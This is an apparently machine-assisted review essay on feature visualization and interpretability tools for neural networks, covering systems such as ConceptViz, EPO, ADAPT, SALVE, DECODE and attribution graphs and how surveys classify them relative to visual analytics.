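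This design follows VisMaster's advice to analyse first and show the important things, since nobody could browse 26 layers of 16,384 features. But the search and the map both depend on the labels. A feature for medieval castles mislabelled "legal terms" won't appear in a search for castles. Neighbours on the map have similar labels, but they may not have similar directions or roles in the model. The plot of passages can expose a bad label, but only after the user has found the feature.

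### Looking for plants

In one of the paper's two usage scenarios, a user searches for "plant". ConceptViz suggests a longer query that mentions cultivation and agriculture and matches more labels. The early layers match best, so the user picks the fourth, zooms in on a region of the map about the environment, and finds feature 983, labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The words it makes likely include "plant", "plants" and "planted", which fits the label.

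One passage in the plot, which uses the word "plant" to mean a factory, has a high activation but a low similarity to the label. The user suspects that the feature mainly responds to the word and tests this on new sentences that contain "plant". Finally, the user steers the model as it continues a sentence about entering a beautiful garden. The text mentions more plants when the feature is raised, and says more about the surroundings and the visitor's feelings when it is suppressed.

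The linked views clearly help here, because the label and the list of likely words would not have revealed the factory. The last two tests are weaker. The user wanted to know whether the feature responds to the word "plant" or to its meaning, and sentences containing the word can only partly answer that. Sentences about oaks and ferns that don't contain the word would also be worth testing. The garden prompt has a similar problem, and a prompt about a factory would have shown more, because a model is already likely to mention plants when writing about a garden.

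The other scenario includes a better test, because the result could have ruled out the explanation the user settles on. The user finds a feature that responds to superheroes, then tries other kinds of hero. The feature responds to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or the Chinese folk hero Sun Wukong, so the user concludes that it is specific to entertainment franchises.

The effects of steering are harder to judge if the model picks its words partly at random, because two outputs may then differ by chance. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents GROVE, a display for such cases that merges many outputs into a graph whose paths branch where the texts differ. In crowdsourced studies with 47, 44 and 40 participants, people were more accurate with the graph when judging which of two sets of outputs was more varied, but more accurate with a plain list when finding specific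 differences. Someone checking whether steering adds plants to a text would probably do best with a long list of outputs at each steering strength.

### What the user study measured

Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz with 12 computer science students who had taken part in research on language models. Three had experience with explaining AI systems. After 20 minutes of training, each had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a concept of their own choice. They then filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview.

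Average ratings ranged from 4.33 out of 5 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the workflow and for willingness to use the system again. Nobody disagreed with any of the ten statements. In the interviews, however, one participant said that relevant and irrelevant features weren't far enough apart on the map, and that steering sometimes took several attempts to produce anything useful.

These ratings show that the students liked the system. The paper doesn't report whether they chose a good feature for negative emotions, how long it took them or whether they agreed with each other, although everyone did the same task. No group used Neuronpedia alone, so the study can't show what ConceptViz adds to it. The GROVE studies did compare two displays on the same tasks, and the new display did worse on some of them.

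### Writing text that activates a feature

Thompson and colleagues returned to optimization with a method that never leaves the space of real tokens. They call it "dreaming", because they thought "feature visualization" was the wrong name for something without pictures. The method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), adapts a technique for finding prompts that make models misbehave:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
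2. For every position, use the gradient to list the 512 tokens that look most promising.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token with one from the list.
4. Run all the variants through the model, and keep the best ones.
5. Repeat from step 2, 300 times in all.

The gradient only suggests candidates, and the actual activations decide between them. This is expensive, since each search tests about 77,000 variants.

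Without further restraint the result is gibberish, much as unrestrained searches on images produce noise. EPO therefore scores each prompt $t$ by

$$f(t) - \lambda\,c(t)$$

where $f$ is the activation and $c$ measures how improbable the tokens are, on average, according to a language model. Ordinary 12-token passages have a $c$ of about 3.7. The eight prompts use different values of $\lambda$, so the user gets a range from fluent to strongly activating text.

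Two prompts for one neuron in the model Pythia-12B show the trade-off between activation and $c$. The first, "priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if", has an activation of 6.71 and a $c$ of 3.81. The second, "arrows kindly headed link to a topic, for EX'd example", has an activation of 8.85 and a $c$ of 7.25. The score is the activation minus $\lambda c$. With $\lambda = 1$, the first prompt scores higher, at 2.90 compared with 1.60. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the second scores higher, at 8.13 compared with 6.33.

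This neuron responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", to the Spanish "ejemplo" and to misspellings such as "exmaple", which would be hard to find in a collection of texts. Optimized prompts about as fluent as ordinary text activated it by 1 to 1.5 more than the most activating passages from 500 million tokens. But at activations below 5, the neuron also responds to many other things. Thompson and colleagues warn that dreaming can mislead when the strongest prompts aren't typical, a weakness that Geirhos and colleagues analysed for images.

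Optimization is also unreliable. In 60 runs on this neuron, the best activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. When the researchers targeted random directions instead of neurons and allowed only reasonably fluent prompts, searching 100 million tokens of real text worked slightly better than optimization.

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) applied text optimization to 486 sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B. Their method first builds several promising prompts word by word, then improves them separately so that one early success doesn't displace the others. It reached a higher activation than EPO for 78.6 percent of the features. They also found that adding a fluency penalty to an older method lowered the activations without making the prompts noticeably easier to interpret. Prompts that activated a feature more strongly than any passage in the dataset were mostly interpretable,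 even without a fluency constraint.

Three raters, one of them an author, found ADAPT's prompts easier to interpret than the older method's, but they had already seen a label and the top passages for each feature. Their ratings measure whether they could recognize a known pattern in a prompt, which is easier than discovering the pattern from the prompt alone.

Most tools still use passages from a dataset, in large part because optimization takes so much computing time. An ADAPT search takes about 80 seconds on one graphics processor, so a single layer with 16,384 features would take about 15 days. One pass through a collection of texts finds examples for all the features at once. Real passages are also readable without a penalty term to discourage unnatural text, and they can show moderate activations. Optimization makes more sense when someone cares about only a few features or suspects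 a trigger that is missing from the collection. It can also target combinations of features that have no stored examples.

### Activation maximization on autoencoder features of images

The same kind of feature can be visualized in image networks without the difficulty that tokens cause. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer before the class scores of a ResNet-18 image classifier. The gradient of a feature's activation passes back through the encoder and the network to the pixels, so ordinary activation maximization works. For a feature active mainly in photographs of golf balls, the optimization started from noise, then produced circular shapes, and ended with the dimpled texture of a golf ball.

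The picture is easy to understand, but the case is a simple one because a single feature dominates each class in this network. Flovik chose features by how strongly they are active for a class. An image optimized for the class score, as in the 2013 method, might look much the same, so the example doesn't show what the autoencoder adds.

His interventions are more informative. Where ConceptViz changes activations temporarily, SALVE edits the network's weights permanently. To suppress a feature, it changes each weight $w$ from an activation to a class score into

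$$w' = w \cdot \max(0,\; 1 - \alpha\,|c|)$$

where $c$ is that activation's entry in the feature's direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. Suppose two activations of 3 and 2 both have a weight of 1, so the class score is 5. If their entries are 0.5 and 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 2, the weights become 0 and 0.8, and the score falls to 1.6.

Suppressing the main church feature reduced the accuracy on churches almost to zero and barely affected the other classes. Both churches and old petrol pumps activate a feature for towers, but suppressing it lowered the accuracy only for petrol pumps and left churches largely unaffected. The top photographs for the feature couldn't have shown this difference. Flovik suggests that the network has other ways to recognize a church, such as stained glass.

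### When the label is wrong

A serious objection to displays like ConceptViz is that a language model writes the labels and, in many projects, a language model also grades them, so the user may read a confident description that nobody has checked. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual analytics system for finding such failures. For every feature, it shows 20 passages from across its activation range, labels from three language models, the points on which those labels agree, and three automatic scores per label.

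DECODE also places similar features side by side. One feature in Gemma 2 9B was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". Its neighbour was accurately labelled and active only on "state". Comparing the two suggested that the first feature covers every word beginning with "sta" except "state". The first feature's examples alone could not reveal this exception, because they all fitted the pattern and a list of examples doesn't show what is missing from it.

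Three experts each spent about two hours sorting the 16,384 features of one layer into five categories. Each assigned final categories to 85 to 106 features by hand, and a classifier trained on their decisions sorted the rest. By this method, 45 to 51 percent of the features had good labels, and 43 to 46 percent were "noisy", meaning their passages had no common pattern.

These percentages are rough. Kim and colleagues compared the results with 233 features that one of them had labelled with help from a language model. On a measure that averages performance over the five categories, where 1 is a perfect score, the experts' own decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. The 233 features were harder than average for the classifier, and their labels are not ground truth.

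"Noisy" may also partly mean that the expert didn't see the pattern. One expert rejected the label "missing" for a feature after finding few passages that matched, then took a second look, noticed phrases like "citation omitted" and accepted the label. The experts spent only about a minute on each decision.

The comparison with automatic scores supports the objection more directly. When Kim and colleagues classified features by score alone, 58 percent of the features marked as noisy in the comparison set passed as well explained, so a high score isn't enough to trust a label. Pooling the decisions of all three experts raised the overall result from about 0.4 to 0.62, mainly because more features had a human decision.

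*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for exploring models that sort texts into categories. For a model that classifies news articles, SAEfarer can rank features by how often the model is wrong when they are active. If a feature is active in 200 articles and the model mistakes 30 of them for business news, the feature scores 15 percent for that error. A feature active in only four articles would score 50 percent with two such errors, so it helps that the tool also shows how often each feature is active.

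Five doctoral students tried SAEfarer, and several asked to see whole articles. The tool showed only the most active token and a few words around it, but the activation can depend on words much earlier in the text, so a student who copied a snippet into the test box could get a different activation than the tool displayed. Students also sometimes couldn't tell from the snippet whether the model had made a mistake or the article was mislabeled in the dataset. One student thought the tool was good but limited by the quality of its autoencoders.

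### Attribution graphs

A display of single features doesn't show how they work together on a given text. Since 2025, researchers have used *attribution graphs* to show this. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the nodes as the input tokens, the features active at each layer and position, and the possible outputs. The links show how much each node contributes to later ones, including the outputs, which Summit's graphs left out. These graphs use *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what a part of the network computes instead of reconstructing its activations. The program also freezes the network's non-linear steps at their values for the given text, so that contributions add up. The graph therefore describes only that text, and a small change of wording may produce a different graph.

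*CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an interactive interface for these graphs. Selecting a feature shows its top tokens, example passages and automatic label. Users can also group features, connect the groups and intervene on a whole group to test whether it has the expected effect. Grouping is necessary because most graphs have too many nodes for a person to interpret, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) points out. Its method groups features automatically by how they respond to test prompts. The method uses fixed thresholds, so a researcher can look up why a feature was put in a group and move it.

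Bad labels are more harmful in a graph than in a list. If each label is right 90 percent of the time and errors are independent, all the labels on a path of five features are right only 59 percent of the time, but the path may still read like a sensible chain of reasoning. *Probe Prompting* checks for this by swapping a group's features and comparing the effect with that of swapping randomly chosen ones.

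## Where feature visualization belongs among the tools

ConceptViz is a visual analytics system by either standard definition, because a program searches and arranges the features and the user explores the result. The golf-ball image from SALVE is harder to classify. An algorithm made it and nobody has to interact with it, but it is still a picture that helps people analyse a network. Some surveys treat feature visualization as an algorithm that visual analytics systems can use. Others count it as one of many ways to visualize a model, or group it with attribution and circuit analysis as an interpretability method.

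### Surveys that ask for interaction

Hohman and colleagues list "Algorithms for Attribution & Feature Visualization" under *how*, next to scatter plots, line charts and interactive experimentation. They say interactivity is uncommon in this work because its main contribution is usually an algorithm, so they name the best-known techniques without going into detail and suggest that visual analytics systems could incorporate them in the future. They didn't strictly require interaction for inclusion, and their survey also covers some static images from AI and computer vision.

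Yuan and colleagues searched mainly visualization venues. They acknowledge the AI community's work on "visually explaining feature detectors" but refer readers to other surveys for it. This divides the literature by research community rather than by method, so the same optimized image could be included or left out depending on where its makers published it.

*State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning* (La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues, 2023) has the strictest inclusion rule. It includes only papers that present a system in which the user "can actively interact with the data/model". It excludes static visualizations and explanation methods not built into a visual analytics system. Of the 196 papers first collected, 67 remained.

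The survey sorts these systems by the kind of explanation they offer: feature attribution, learned features, explanations by examples, counterfactuals (similar inputs that get a different prediction) and model behaviour. Feature visualization falls under learned features, which includes both optimized images and dataset examples. Because the survey covers systems, an optimized image would not qualify on its own, but a system that displays one would.

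La Rosa and colleagues found that most systems use learned features as a secondary tool, often in a pop-up or separate view. A few, including CNNVis, Summit and BLUFF, build the main display from them. BLUFF helps users understand how an attack makes a network mistake a giant panda for an armadillo. It displays only the neurons and connections whose behaviour the attack changes significantly, and pointing at a neuron brings up real and generated images that activate it. The images suggest what each neuron responds to, but users learn which neurons matter from the comparison of the network before and after the attack.

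Other surveys set a similar boundary. In *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2020), Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues leave out solutions that exist "solely at the algorithmic level", although they note the growing interest in them. *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also defines the field by its interactive visual interfaces.

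### Any picture of a model

Wu and colleagues define *model visualization* more broadly, as the use of computer-generated visual representations of models to gain insight, and they don't require interaction. They also treat "interpretable machine learning" and "explainable AI" as other names for the same area.

The framework starts with *listeners*, which record something about a model, such as its structure, weights or activations. Passive listeners record without disturbing the model, while active ones change something, usually the input, to see how the model reacts. Activation maximization is the framework's example of an active listener. Algorithms then turn the recorded signals into data that ordinary visualization methods can display.

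This definition covers everything from the 2009 grids to ConceptViz, and whether a picture qualifies doesn't depend on the software around it. But it also groups an optimized image with a bar chart of error rates, which explains nothing about how a model works. Some explanations, such as the accuracy of a probe or a written label for a feature, involve no picture, so visualization and explanation only partly overlap.

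Wu and colleagues didn't apply the definition to their own collection of papers either. They took papers only from visualization conferences, reasoning that most model visualization research comes from the visual analytics community. The papers that introduced and improved activation maximization appeared elsewhere, so they couldn't be included.

The broad and narrow views also conflict less than they seem to, because Wu and colleagues define model visualization, not visual analytics. Someone could agree that the golf-ball image visualizes a model and still deny that it is visual analytics.

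### Relatives in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers classify methods by the question they are used to answer. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* described two main threads of research, feature visualization and attribution. Researchers use the first to find what a network, or part of one, responds to, and the second to find which part of an example is responsible for the network's activations.

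*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three threads of research. The first builds models that are interpretable by design. The second explains particular decisions, mainly through attribution. The third, *mechanistic interpretability*, studies how a network solves a general class of problems. The paper places feature visualization in this third thread, as early work alongside Network Dissection, and describes circuit analysis as a more recent development. Feature visualization and attribution, which were treated as related in 2017, are therefore now in different threads.

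Sharkey and colleagues also divide reverse engineering a network into three steps: decomposing it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Feature visualization helps with the second step. In ConceptViz, a sparse autoencoder decomposes the network, and users describe a feature with the help of text passages, then test the description by steering the model. The researchers who studied curve detectors took neurons as the parts, described them partly with optimized images, and tested their account by building artificial neurons.

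This division helps locate failures. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, the problem is in the decomposition, and a clearer image of the neuron won't solve it. If a neuron has one clear meaning but its image is noisy, the problem is in the description, and a better regularizer might help.

Other reviews separate observing a network from intervening on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) classes feature visualization as observation, together with probes, sparse autoencoders and "exemplar methods", its name for finding dataset examples. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability for language models in finance, likewise lists it with probes under observational techniques. (That review credits activation maximization to Zeiler and Fergus, but their deconvnet doesn't optimize an image.)

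Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, sort methods into four groups: representation visualization, representation disentanglement, causal intervention and circuit tracking. The visualization group covers methods that observe activations without altering them and so suggest hypotheses. It is an odd mixture, because it includes probes and its main worked example is the gradient of a layer's activations with respect to one input, which most researchers would call attribution.

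*Understanding AI from the Inside* uses a stricter definition, under which mechanistic analysis must examine a model's internals and establish causes by intervening on them. The review credits the feature visualization studies in Distill with helping to lay the foundations of mechanistic interpretability. However, an optimized image alone meets only the first requirement, so this definition would exclude feature visualization from the field. Feature visualization also falls outside the strict definition of visual analytics because it lacks interaction.

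The same review reasonably gives descriptive methods a role in mechanistic analysis, since they often supply the targets for interventions. A probe can become part of such an analysis once researchers use the probe's direction to change the model's activations. An optimized image can serve the same purpose if researchers test a hypothesis based on it.

### What each tool can answer

The table separates optimized images from dataset examples, although both are feature visualization, because they need different things and fail in different ways.

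| Tool | Question it answers | What it needs | What it shows | One input or the model in general | Does it test a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization by optimization | What input would activate this part most? | A trained network, its gradients and usually a regularizer | Artificial images or text | General, for one part of the network | Only whether the input raises the activation |
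| Dataset examples | Which real inputs activate this part? | A dataset and its activations | Real images or passages | General, within the dataset | No |
| Attribution | Which parts of this input contributed to this output? | One input and, for many methods, gradients | Heatmap or scores | Usually one input | Only if the method changes the input and measures the effect |
| Projection plots | Which inputs have similar activations? | Activations for many inputs | Scatter plot | General, within the dataset | No |
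| Probes | Can a simple classifier find this information in a layer? | Activations for labelled examples | Accuracy on new examples | General, for one property | No |
| Interventions | What happens if this part changes? | A way to alter activations or weights | Change in the output | Either | Yes |
| Interactive systems | Whatever the user wants to find out, within the system's limits | Some of the methods above and an interface | Linked views | Often both | Only if users can change the input or the network |

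Reviews use contradictory terms for the fifth column. La Rosa and colleagues call learned features *global* because they describe how a network behaves over many inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* calls feature visualization *local* because it usually concerns a single neuron. Both are right, because *global* here refers to the range of inputs and *local* to how much of the network is covered. For example, the optimized image for a curve detector covers one neuron and isn't tied to any particular photograph, whereas a saliency map for a class score covers the whole path from pixels to score for a single photograph.

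The split between observation and intervention in the last column is also a simplification. Activation maximization changes an image repeatedly and measures the effect on a neuron, so it shows that the final image causes a high activation. But it doesn't test whether that activation affects anything the network does.

Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate the difference on a transformer that classifies sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a recording over time. A gradient map for the sixth layer highlighted certain moments at middle to high frequencies, where a small change in the recording would affect that layer most. The map did not show whether such a change would alter the classification.

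They then ran the network on a recording of rain and replaced the output of one module in the first block with that module's output for a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed. Replacing the output of the corresponding module in the second or third block also changed the answer.

The swap tests a cause, but only narrowly, because a module so close to the input may carry information about most of the recording. The swap therefore doesn't show which property of the sound made the difference. *Mechanist* (2026), which organizes interpretability methods for language models and multimodal models into a library, cautions that interventions test directly whether a part is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, but the answer depends on what researchers put in the part's place and what they compare it with. Exact interventions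 can also take a lot of computation, so researchers often narrow down the candidates first with methods that need less.

### The cases that divide the three views

CNNVis, ActiVis, Summit and ConceptViz are clearly visual analytics, since they all combine automated analysis with an interactive display. The 2009 grids and the 2013 class images visualize a model and belong to interpretability research, but they are clearly not visual analytics because the reader can only look at them.

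Summit is both visual analytics and feature visualization, but neither category contains the other. ActiVis is visual analytics without optimized images or a display of the inputs that most activate a neuron, and the 2009 grids are feature visualization without an interactive system.

The difficult examples lie between a printed picture and a full system:

- ShapeShop, which Hohman and colleagues describe, lets beginners choose classes from a set of simple shapes, adjust a few settings, train a classifier and see activation maximization images of its classes, all in real time. Here the user interacts with the conditions that produce the images. ShapeShop therefore satisfies the narrow view, and it shows that activation maximization isn't static by nature. With larger networks, the obstacle is largely computing time.
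- The Deep Visualization Toolbox computes activations live from a camera but loads its optimized images from storage. Hohman and colleagues count it as visual analytics. That seems right, because users can show the camera something new and compare the network's response with the stored images.
- OpenAI's Microscope stores all its images too, but has no camera. Users can follow their own questions from neuron to neuron, although they can't try a new photograph. The lack of live computation isn't a good reason to exclude it, since ActiVis also computes its activations in advance. Microscope is best described as a limited visual analytics system.
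- The 2017 article *Feature Visualization* contains interactive diagrams. Readers can explore them, but the authors had already chosen the examples to make particular points. This is closer to a printed chart than to an analysis session.
- A researcher who makes an image with Lucid, changes the objective and runs the code again is going through VisMaster's loop without a purpose-built interface. A survey of systems would leave this out, but a study of how people analyse networks should include it.

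The last example is the hardest to fit into the narrow view, because it shows that interaction is a matter of degree. A code notebook responds slowly and requires programming, but it lets researchers ask questions that the designer of a graphical tool may not have foreseen.

### An interpretability method that visual analytics can use

The cases fit best if we classify feature visualization and visual analytics as different kinds of thing. Feature visualization is a method for describing what part of a network responds to. Visual analytics is a way of working in which a person and a program take turns analysing something through an interactive display, and feature visualization can supply some of the display's content. Attribution, probes and the other entries in the table, except the last, are related methods.

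Few people would call t-SNE, a dimensionality reduction algorithm, visual analytics in itself. A t-SNE plot in a printed paper is only the algorithm's output, but one in ActiVis is part of a visual analytics system because users can highlight a group of points or select one for closer inspection. There is no reason to treat activation maximization differently.

The strongest reason to keep the terms "method" and "system" apart is that methods and systems need different evidence. A method needs tests of whether its images describe a neuron correctly, such as the prediction experiments by Borowski and colleagues, while a system needs tests of whether its users find and fix more problems than people using their usual software. Success in one kind of test doesn't imply success in the other. The students who tried ConceptViz could have enjoyed using it even if many of its labels were wrong, and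 an accurate image could be useless in a system that gives users no way to find the neuron they need.

Reasoning from a static image is not enough to make a paper visual analytics. Scientists reason with printed charts all the time, so nearly every paper with a figure would qualify, and the term would no longer distinguish anything. A defender of the broad view could object that this puts the interface before the reasoning, since the 2005 definition describes visual analytics as a science of reasoning, and Erhan and colleagues changed their minds about a deep belief network after looking at a static grid.

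Interaction can also change what people find out. The live display in the Deep Visualization Toolbox clearly showed that a channel responded to flowers, which the stored images had revealed only partly or not at all. But interaction doesn't guarantee good reasoning. Susan, the fictional user of ActiVis, could have checked her last inference in the tool but didn't, whereas Carter and colleagues tested their idea about baseballs and sharks with a separate experiment.

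One drawback of this classification is that the same image can count as part of a visual analytics system in one setting and not in another. An activation atlas counts on a website where people can zoom in and compare regions, but not on paper. This is tolerable if "visual analytics" describes how people work rather than the image, but it makes papers harder to count, because anyone surveying them has to judge the software as well as the method.

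More seriously, it encourages the two research communities to keep working separately. Surveys of visual analytics can pass over the details of feature visualization, as Hohman and colleagues did, and designers who rely on those surveys may treat the images as a finished component. La Rosa and colleagues report that systems displaying learned features rely on well-established techniques. A designer who therefore applies the 2017 method to a recent transformer could build an excellent interface around images that are mostly noise. The separation can also harm developers of new methods, who may compare the quality of single images without considering how anyone would search through thousands of them.
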